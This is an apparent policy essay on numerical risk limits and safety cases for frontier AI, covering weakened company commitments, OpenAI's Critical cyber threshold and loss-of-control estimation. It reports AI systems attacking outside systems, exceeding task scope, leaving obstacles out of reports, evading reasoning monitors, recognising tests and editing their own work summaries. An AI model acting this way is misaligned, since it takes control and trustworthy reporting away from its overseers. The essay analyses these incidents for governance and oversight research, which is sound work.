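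With three factors, the company at 2 percent can meet the limit by lowering each by about a fifth. At 10 percent, it would have to more than halve each one, and a reviewer would probably ask why. A limit therefore gives real protection against a large excess but little against a small one.

The table also shows that a more detailed risk model is easier to understate risk with, even though it looks more rigorous. If the model multiplies ten factors, a company at twice its limit needs to lower each estimate by only 7 percent to meet it. The detail helps outsiders only if the company publishes the inputs.

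A company would find it harder to shade its risk estimate if it published the inputs before training the model and logged every later change. If it assumed 400 attacks a year in January and 300 in June, outsiders could ask why the number fell. This applies GovAI's reasoning about the limit to the estimate. A company could still choose low inputs at the start, but it would have to do so before it knew how low they needed to be to meet the limit.

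### What companies did with their own commitments

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them. SaferAI's researchers listed the changes that weakened a commitment or made it less specific.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts test the safeguards | The company "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
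| xAI | Notifies law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Trigger for AI research: substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Two cyber triggers with numerical benchmarks | One trigger without them |
| Google DeepMind | Red teaming and new threat models "will" update the safety case | The company "may" update it if monitoring shows a need |
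| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils that review decisions | "Appropriate governance function" |

Google DeepMind's provision on comparing its models with competitors' was also new in the later version. Neither company clearly justified these changes. SaferAI's researchers point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned that a commitment was badly designed or has weakened it. They contrast this with Anthropic, which published extensive reasons when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

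The list covers only two companies and only changes for the worse. It leaves out, for example, that Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models that only its staff use. But it shows that companies reword triggers, and that a reader can rarely tell how much extra risk the new wording allows.

If Google DeepMind had published a promise to keep the probability of a certain harm below 1 percent a year, readers could have asked whether the vaguer trigger still did so. The limit wouldn't have prevented the change, though, and the company could have weakened the limit too, replacing "1 percent" with "low" just as it replaced "2x" with "historical rates".

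Promises to pause are the closest companies have come to a binding limit, and these have weakened too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines. Some made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. The reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally.

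These four companies received the highest grades in the index, so the retreat wasn't confined to careless developers. It also did little to lower their grades. Anthropic, which had removed its implied pause in February, kept the C+ it had received in the previous edition. The overall grade covers 37 indicators, so one broken promise has a small effect, and a company deciding whether to abandon a limit might take that into account.

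The same reviewers' evidence ended on 3 June 2026, before several companies voluntarily slowed down. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in the autumn, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic said its decision was unrelated to any security incident. Companies can therefore stop without having promised to, but without a stated limit, outsiders don't know what made them stop or what would justify starting again.

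### OpenAI's Critical threshold in 2026

The best test of a capability trigger so far is OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it began with OpenAI changing the rule. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated a promise from its first Preparedness Framework to continue developing only models that scored "high" or below after mitigation. The second version of the framework, published two months later, allows OpenAI to continue developing a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

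The first Critical model arrived 17 months after that. It isn't clear that the old rule would have stopped it, because OpenAI might have scored the model lower with its safeguards in place. Neither version put a number on the remaining risk, so readers can't tell whether the revision loosened the standard or only described it better.

On 7 August 2026, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company responded to both events by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and applied its strictest controls to Astra. New monitoring added an estimated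 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

This sequence is evidence against the strongest form of the gaming argument, because OpenAI declared that its model had reached the highest level even though that meant delays and expense. But the revised rule allowed a release with safeguards, so the consequences were milder than under a ban. And the Hugging Face attack had already drawn attention to the company's models. One case isn't enough to separate these explanations, though it fits the view that companies report more honestly when the consequences are mild.

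Suppose OpenAI had replaced "sufficiently" with a promise that releasing Astra wouldn't raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by more than 0.5 percentage points. If it had estimated that the unprotected model would raise the chance by 4 points, its protections would have had to remove 87.5 percent of the added risk, a target that outside testers could have examined. The target would have been 75 percent with an estimate of 2 points, and about 94 percent with an estimate of 8. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after suspecting that it was Critical, so unless the company had built its risk model beforehand, it would have chosen among these estimates under the pressure that GovAI wants to avoid.

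**A limit on models in testing.** The Hugging Face attack happened before any release, so a limit on released models wouldn't have covered it. A limit on all models would have applied, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers only far larger disasters, so a company could have estimated its risk accurately, stayed below the limit and still lost control of its agents. To cover such incidents, the limit would also need to cap much less severe harms, for example at one intrusion into another organisation's systems a year. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Depending on how many of those were intrusions, counting them might have shown that OpenAI had exceeded such a limit, without any need to estimate a probability.

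At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that the model hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI acted on this flaw in the model's behaviour without a numerical limit. A limit might have added nothing to that decision, but it would have helped readers assess the next one.

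In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card, which reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. The new model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Comparing it with the previous model shows whether the company is slipping, but not whether either model was safe enough. A fixed limit, such as one on the share of tasks in which a model exceeds its authority, would have shown why GPT-6.1 failed and whether GPT-6.2 passed. The limit would depend on tests that represent real use, and it is doubtful that these do, because GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

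OpenAI has since added a requirement that resembles one of the researchers' ideas. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's first guidelines covered only this kind of training, not use by staff and customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. In November, OpenAI said it now requires safety cases and reviews safety at each stage from research to release.

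A stated risk limit would give a safety case a specific claim to prove, such as that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack rises by no more than 0.5 percentage points. A reviewer could then reject the company's argument without disputing how much risk is acceptable. If the safety case only has to show that "the risk is acceptable", the people who approve it also decide what it has to prove. The limit and the safety case would therefore work better together than separately, although OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

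### Separate assessors, outside reviewers and regulators

One remedy for shading is to have one group estimate the number of attackers, another the chance of success and a third the damage, without any group knowing the limit or the others' answers. Carpenter and colleagues propose something similar for scenario writers and underwriters.

Separating the three groups stops any of them from aiming for a figure just under the limit, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. They all know that a lower estimate is more convenient, and if each independently lowers its own a little, the reductions still multiply. The assessors therefore also need to have no stake in the release. Few companies have documented even internal independence. In SaferAI's study, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0 on internal audit. OpenAI's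 leaders can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group or decide without it, though a committee of the board can reverse their decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants the leaders' override removed.

Outside review is a stronger remedy, and companies have begun to accept it. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models and systems from the inside. As described in IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they divide the work as follows:

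- Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, which is enough access to catch a company that runs easy tests or ignores a bad result. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI chose the four assessors, none of them has the job of estimating the likelihood of harm, and OpenAI has no limit to compare an estimate with.

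The scope of a review matters as much as its independence. Under the Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored, outsiders checked the company about once a year for "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a risk assessment without judging whether it was right. To prevent a company from shading its risk estimates, reviewers would need to see the inputs, the earlier drafts and the experts' original answers, and be free to publish their own estimate.

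Outsiders would also need measurements they can reproduce. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with companies showing that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each threshold. It favours thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom, the published values come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Even a numerical threshold can therefore leave outsiders dependent on the company's word. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are also hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

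Regulators could make the estimates themselves, so that the company has no role in making them. Regulators have no product to launch, though they may be biased in other ways, for example by fear of blame after a disaster or a wish to help a national industry. The larger difficulty is that they may lack the necessary information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. His complaint describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested this claim, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. But a regulator that received so little could not estimate the risk better than the company does.

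### Which failures need outside enforcement

A published risk limit could fix the failures that come from leaving the standard unstated. Executives couldn't choose how much risk to accept after seeing a result and then claim that had always been their standard. Readers could compare a rewritten trigger or a new model with a fixed limit instead of the previous version. The limit could also fill part of a gap in recent proposals for an industry-wide pause, which, as the Future of Life Institute observes, don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A pause could start when estimated risk exceeds the limit and end when it falls back below, but the limit wouldn't settle who decides.

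The remaining failures would occur with any kind of threshold. A company can delete a risk limit as easily as a capability trigger, distort an estimate or test result that nobody else can check, and conceal its incidents. Its leaders can overrule their own advisers. Any company that considers stopping alone also faces competitive pressure, whatever rule it has adopted. Someone outside the company needs the power to demand information and to stop a release.

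Governments have already used such powers without a numerical limit. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. In November Bonta sued OpenAI, calling the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

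Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If OpenAI had published a risk limit and its own staff had estimated a higher risk, a court could use those documents to decide whether the company had kept its word, which would be easier than deciding whether the attack was foreseeable. That is the best reason for a regulator to want a published limit, but it also gives a company's lawyers a good reason to avoid writing one.

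California law adds to companies' reluctance to state precise limits, because it fines them for violating their own frameworks, which makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. OpenAI also keeps its legal framework separate from its voluntary one, which may define catastrophic risk differently, so the state might not be able to enforce a limit in the voluntary document. As long as companies can choose whether to state a limit and where to put it, the most careful ones face the most liability. Requiring every large developer to state a limit in the same form, in the document that regulators enforce, would remove that disadvantage.

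## Applying risk thresholds to loss of control

If every large developer had to state its risk limits in the same form, the hardest one to fill in would be the limit for loss of control. Estimates of AI-enabled cybercrime are poor, but modellers can at least start from known criminals, ransom payments and past attacks. They have nothing comparable for an AI system that people can't stop. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed loss-of-control risk assessment as a research topic of its own, separate from general work on predicting AI's effects. (Unless a source is named, the figures in the examples below are invented.)

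### Why the method for misuse fits badly

No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so modellers cannot estimate the likelihood from past frequency. The risk would not exist without AI, so the marginal risk from AI as a whole equals the absolute risk, and regulators do not need to estimate a non-AI baseline.

Irreversible harm is a bigger obstacle to applying thresholds to loss of control. A company that exceeds a limit on cybercrime can see the losses and improve its safeguards for the next year, but there may be no second attempt after a permanent loss of control. A yearly limit of 1 percent would still allow a cumulative risk of about 40 percent over 50 years, and for irreversible harm the cumulative risk matters more than the risk in any single year.

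Copies of a model can also fail together. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1 percent chance of seriously defying its instructions. If the failures are independent, the developer should expect about one copy to fail, and staff may catch it. But the copies all come from the same training, and if they share a flaw, there may instead be a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 fail at once. The average number of failures is one in both cases, but the second case is much more dangerous. A safeguard can share the flaw too. A monitor that misses 1 percent of bad actions cuts the risk a hundredfold, but if the monitor is another copy of the same model, it may miss all of them.

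A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists this among the reasons why AI companies can't simply learn from accidents as older industries did. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its model has a harmful hidden goal, and its tests would expose nine out of ten such models. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1 percent. But if such models usually recognise the tests and only one in ten is exposed, a clean result lowers the chance only to 0.9 percent, and the developer can't tell from that result which case applies.

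| Step in a misuse estimate | What remains for loss of control |
|---|---|
| Define the harm | Possible once people agree which degree of lost control they mean |
| Count attackers and attempts | Developers can count runs of a model, but the runs may fail together |
| Estimate the chance of success | Tests can measure the necessary skills, but are less reliable on whether the model would use them |
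| Estimate the damage | No records of losses and no obvious maximum |
| Test the safeguards | Mostly survives, since staff can attack their own monitoring and containment |
| Compare the estimate with later figures | Works only for small incidents |

Loss of control has no settled definition. California's law, the EU's code of practice and a US Senate bill all refer to it, but *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research's summary of its policy work, says that policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of the term. Apollo's own proposal, *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), grades loss of control by severity and persistence, from deviation to strict loss. A threshold that doesn't specify the grade could apply equally to an agent that uploads a file without permission and to the end of human government.

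### Google's criteria without a number

Google DeepMind used to have no standard for deciding when the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) was acceptable. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company called its misalignment levels exploratory and declined to give them "explicit risk acceptance criteria".

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in effect since April, sets criteria but no numerical threshold. It merges misalignment with the risks of automated AI research and adds a level called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches this level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

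Google will then accept the remaining risk if its safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to "an acceptable level", or if the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Google must also consider its security adequate, and matching the security of comparable models can be enough. It applies the test of remaining risk to public releases and high-risk internal uses, but not to further development, which SaferAI would also want stopped.

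The company therefore now has criteria, which it lacked before, but they depend on its own judgement of what is "acceptable". It admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the earlier trigger but calls the definition "notably vague" and objects that Google doesn't explain which tests would show that a model meets it.

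By October, Google had reported that it couldn't rule out that its new model, without safeguards, was approaching the stealth level, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. For earlier Gemini models, Google DeepMind's researchers had argued that the models lacked the ability to scheme successfully, meaning to deceptively pursue a goal their developer doesn't share. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* proposed that a model that fails its tests "very likely" lacks this ability. That argument gets weaker as a model approaches the stealth level.

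Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a "holistic" assessment of loss-of-control risks, with a section on its key assumptions. thezvi argues that holistic judgement works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails in one that only wants to look safe.

### What "very low" commits Anthropic to

Anthropic rates misalignment risk in words. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company reasons partly by comparison with Fable 5, a model at least as capable that it had rated "very low" risk, and it reports no new worrying tendencies in Opus 5. As thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic also said the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

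Anthropic gave the same "very low" rating to Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gave that model the same rating, although the company considered it riskier than earlier Sonnet models. In all, six models were rated "very low", despite at least one acknowledged increase in risk. Opus 5.5, released in September, was the first of this series to get a different rating, "low".

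Anthropic has published no probability for "very low" or "low" risk. The permitted risk rose tenfold if the ratings meant up to 0.1 percent and up to 1 percent, but doubled if they meant up to 1 percent and up to 2 percent. Readers can still learn from the change that Anthropic noticed an increase, which they wouldn't learn from a company that called every model "acceptable".

Anthropic has committed to publishing an argument for its rating, but not to staying at that level. Its executives still decide each time whether the benefits justify going ahead. A "low" rating doesn't automatically trigger a delay, and a "moderate" one wouldn't either.

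That argument has a fairly stable structure. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, and again in its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic relied on three claims:

- Experience with earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect a dangerous hidden goal.
- Tests before release found no such goal, only limited misbehaviour in particular contexts.
- The model couldn't have undermined those tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks.

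The claim about test results depends on the claim that the model couldn't undermine them, which is the claim most likely to fail as models improve. Readers can see this from the argument's structure, which is an advantage over a bare rating. But the structure doesn't show how much the risk would rise if that claim failed.

These reports take considerable work. The first, Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025), covered sabotage by AI, through which Anthropic expected any loss of control to occur. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, the report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophe.

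For Opus 4.8, Anthropic added two pathways to those it had considered for Mythos: sabotage of research at other AI companies and sabotage of decisions by major governments. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online critique, mentions these additions but mistakenly reports the rating for Opus 4.8 as "low". Anthropic rated it "very low", and later moved to "low" with Opus 5.5.

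### Limits on the chance of extinction

People have proposed numerical limits on the risk of human extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, starts from nuclear power, where regulators require operators to show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. Since extinction would be far worse, he argues for a much lower limit and has suggested around one in 100 million a year. In a world of eight billion people, that is 80 expected deaths a year, not counting the loss of future generations.

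An older example comes from the Manhattan Project. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that the physicist Arthur Compton would not have proceeded with the first atomic bomb test if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate an equivalent figure for the chance of losing control of advanced AI. However, nobody has equations for how a future AI system will behave, whereas Compton's colleagues could work from known nuclear reactions.

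Published estimates are much higher than either limit. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. The table spreads these chances evenly over the years.

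| Estimate | Average chance per year | Multiple of one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | 4,900 |
| AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 39,000 |
| AI researchers, 5% in 100 years | 1 in 1,950 | 51,000 |

Even the most optimistic group's estimate is thousands of times above Russell's limit, so for this comparison it hardly matters which group is right. But the estimates cover all future AI, and most of the danger presumably comes from systems that nobody has built yet. Dividing the estimates by the number of years therefore gives no information about the risk from Opus 5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

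A limit this low would work mainly by putting the burden of proof on the developer. A developer could meet it for a weak model by showing that the model plainly lacks the necessary abilities, but could not do so for a very capable model and so could not proceed. In practice, the limit would act like a capability threshold set where a developer can no longer rule out catastrophe. This is close to Google's wording for its stealth level, except that Google's level triggers a review and this limit would impose a ban.

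One objection is that the estimates are too subjective, and the 2023 survey offers evidence for it. Respondents asked about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by people's inability to control AI gave a median answer of 10 percent. That is twice the 5 percent other respondents gave for AI causing it in any way, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Individual opinions vary even more. Tegmark has put the chance that a race to build superhuman AI ends in loss of control above 90 percent, more than 200 times the superforecasters' figure, though the questions differ. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go very badly, but he has since rejected talk of fixed odds.

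This is a convincing objection to using such numbers to approve a model. A company shouldn't be able to release one because it found a panel that estimated the risk at 0.38 percent instead of 3 percent. It is a weaker reason for governments to do nothing, since they often have to act on contested judgements. If even the least worried forecasters give a figure that would be unacceptable in any other industry, a regulator has reason to demand better evidence, although it can't use the figure to rank models.

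### Why 10 runs in 122 is not a yearly chance of catastrophe

The frequency of some smaller failures has been measured. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its evaluations had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent.

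To convert this into a yearly risk, an analyst would need three quantities:

expected catastrophes a year = N × q × c

N is the number of runs a year, assumed here to be a billion. The chance that a run includes an unsanctioned action is q, and the chance that such an action ends in catastrophe is c. The institute measured q in a test where it had deliberately enabled internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. In everyday use q could be far lower, but it could also be higher for longer tasks or for agents with more authority.

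| | c = 1 in a trillion | c = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| q = 8% | 1 in 12,500 a year | 7.7% a year |
| q = 0.01% | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |

The results differ by a factor of nearly a million, and the evaluation doesn't show which is closest to the truth. Ten incidents without a catastrophe are statistically compatible with any value of c up to about 26 percent. Showing directly that c is below one in a trillion would take about three trillion harmless incidents. The formula also treats each incident as a separate event, an assumption that fails if the copies share a flaw.

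The severity of the incidents matters too. The *Eurasia Review* article distinguishes between an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed attempt to intervene, and a system that nobody can bring back under control. The ten runs were unauthorised actions. The institute found no resulting harm, and it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. Nobody knows how often an unauthorised action would lead to a failed intervention, or how often a failed intervention would lead to permanent loss of control.

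Company disclosures are even harder to convert, because they usually lack a denominator. OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model editing the summaries it used to continue its own work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Without the total number of summaries, readers can't tell whether the fault was common or very rare, and OpenAI warned them not to treat its reports as a measure of how often misalignment occurs. Anthropic disclosed in October that several unintended actions by its models had happened in regular use, so counting only test incidents would miss some.

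A year without a disaster is little reassurance, because the true risk can keep rising until a disaster happens, as thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8*.

### Limits on precursors

Since nobody can count catastrophes, a developer could set limits on events that would probably come before one. In SaferAI's terms, these would be risk indicators and control indicators:

- the share of runs in which an agent exceeds its authority and affects outside systems;
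- the time staff need to stop an agent and everything it has started;
- the share of deliberately planted violations that monitors miss;
- the model's scores on tests of stealth and situational awareness.

Staff can check most of these without knowing whether the model "intends" anything. The *Eurasia Review* article proposes a similar standard for military AI. Operators would have to show, under stress, that they can revoke an agent's authority across every process it has delegated, confirm the revocation from independent records, and keep essential work going without the AI.

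Developers already produce some of the data needed to apply a threshold to loss of control. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the system, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. If it published the number of attempts and successes, outsiders could compare the success rate with a limit.

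Checking such limits requires large samples. If all 122 of the institute's runs had been clean, they would have shown only that the true rate was probably below 2.4 percent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. That is feasible for automated tests, as long as they cover varied situations.

A developer can also choose a precursor limit that is far too loose. For loss of control, xAI's 2025 framework set a limit of less than 50 percent dishonesty on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have passed. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) rated the overall risk of misuse and loss of control as "low", and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still assesses loss of control by measuring the model's behaviour. A limit like the one on MASK is easy to check, but without a risk model it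 doesn't show how a pass relates to the danger.

Pressure to meet the limit could make the indicator less reliable. If a developer trains a model until monitors stop reporting violations, the model may have learned either to behave or to avoid detection. thezvi quotes Google saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. He also reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that it can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when motivated to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. A falling count of violations should therefore reassure a regulator only if the monitors still catch violations planted to test them.

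### Safety cases with and without a probability

A safety case can claim that the chance of catastrophe is below a stated figure, or only that the system is safe enough. Established industries often make only the second claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition that requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, and does not mention probability.

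A very low numerical limit is hard to meet with this kind of argument, because the argument itself may be wrong. Suppose a safety case shows a yearly risk of one in a billion, reviewers are 99 percent sure that its reasoning is sound, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it weren't. The total risk is then about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. That is 1,000 times Russell's limit. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the risk from particle colliders as their example. The same safety case would satisfy a limit of one in 1,000, so whether a numerical claim is feasible depends heavily on how strict the limit is.

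Safety cases for AI usually argue that a model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to try. The talk about Anthropic's pilot describes these three approaches as inadequate for today's models, which can already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. Combining the arguments helps less if the same problem could defeat all of them. If each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in 1,000. If a model that deceives its testers would defeat all three, the chance could be as high as 10 percent. Putting numbers in a safety case at least requires the developer to state any assumption of independence, which can go unstated in a case made only in words.

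Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision the company has already made. They want developers to identify hazards, set an acceptable level of risk and collect evidence from the start of development until the system is retired. Engineers likewise judge an aircraft's safety by decisions made throughout its design as well as by its test flights. OpenAI's new requirement for safety cases before deployment moves in this direction. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, so they might be wary of a single numerical limit.

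### Evidence that would make a number usable

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has dealt with a similar gap between small incidents and disasters. Since 1979, its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has examined incidents at power plants and estimated how likely each was to lead to core damage, given the safety systems that were still working. This probability is c in the formula above, and the commission can estimate it without waiting for meltdowns to occur.

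An investigator could ask the same about an AI incident. In one of the UK institute's ten runs, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. How often do maintainers accept such code? What could the agent have done next, and who would have noticed? For the method to give a trustworthy number, researchers would need several things they mostly lack:

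- an agreed grade of loss of control for the limit to apply to;
- incident counts from ordinary use, with the number of runs and an estimate of how many incidents went unnoticed;
- proof that tests predict behaviour in use, from developers who publish a forecast before release and compare it with what happens afterwards;
- miss rates for each safeguard, measured on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave;
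- measurements of how often safeguards fail together, especially when one AI model monitors another.

The forecasts may be the quickest to obtain. If a developer predicted one unauthorised action per 100,000 runs and observed 50, everyone would learn that its tests were too optimistic, without anyone being seriously harmed. Several consecutive accurate forecasts would justify some trust in a limit on unauthorised actions, and then perhaps in one on failed interventions, which should be rarer.

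A limit on permanent loss of control would depend on extrapolating from smaller failures to one that had never happened. Researchers could test the extrapolation only on existing models, which might not resemble a model able to defeat all its safeguards at once. An inspector could enforce a limit on the smaller failures much sooner.
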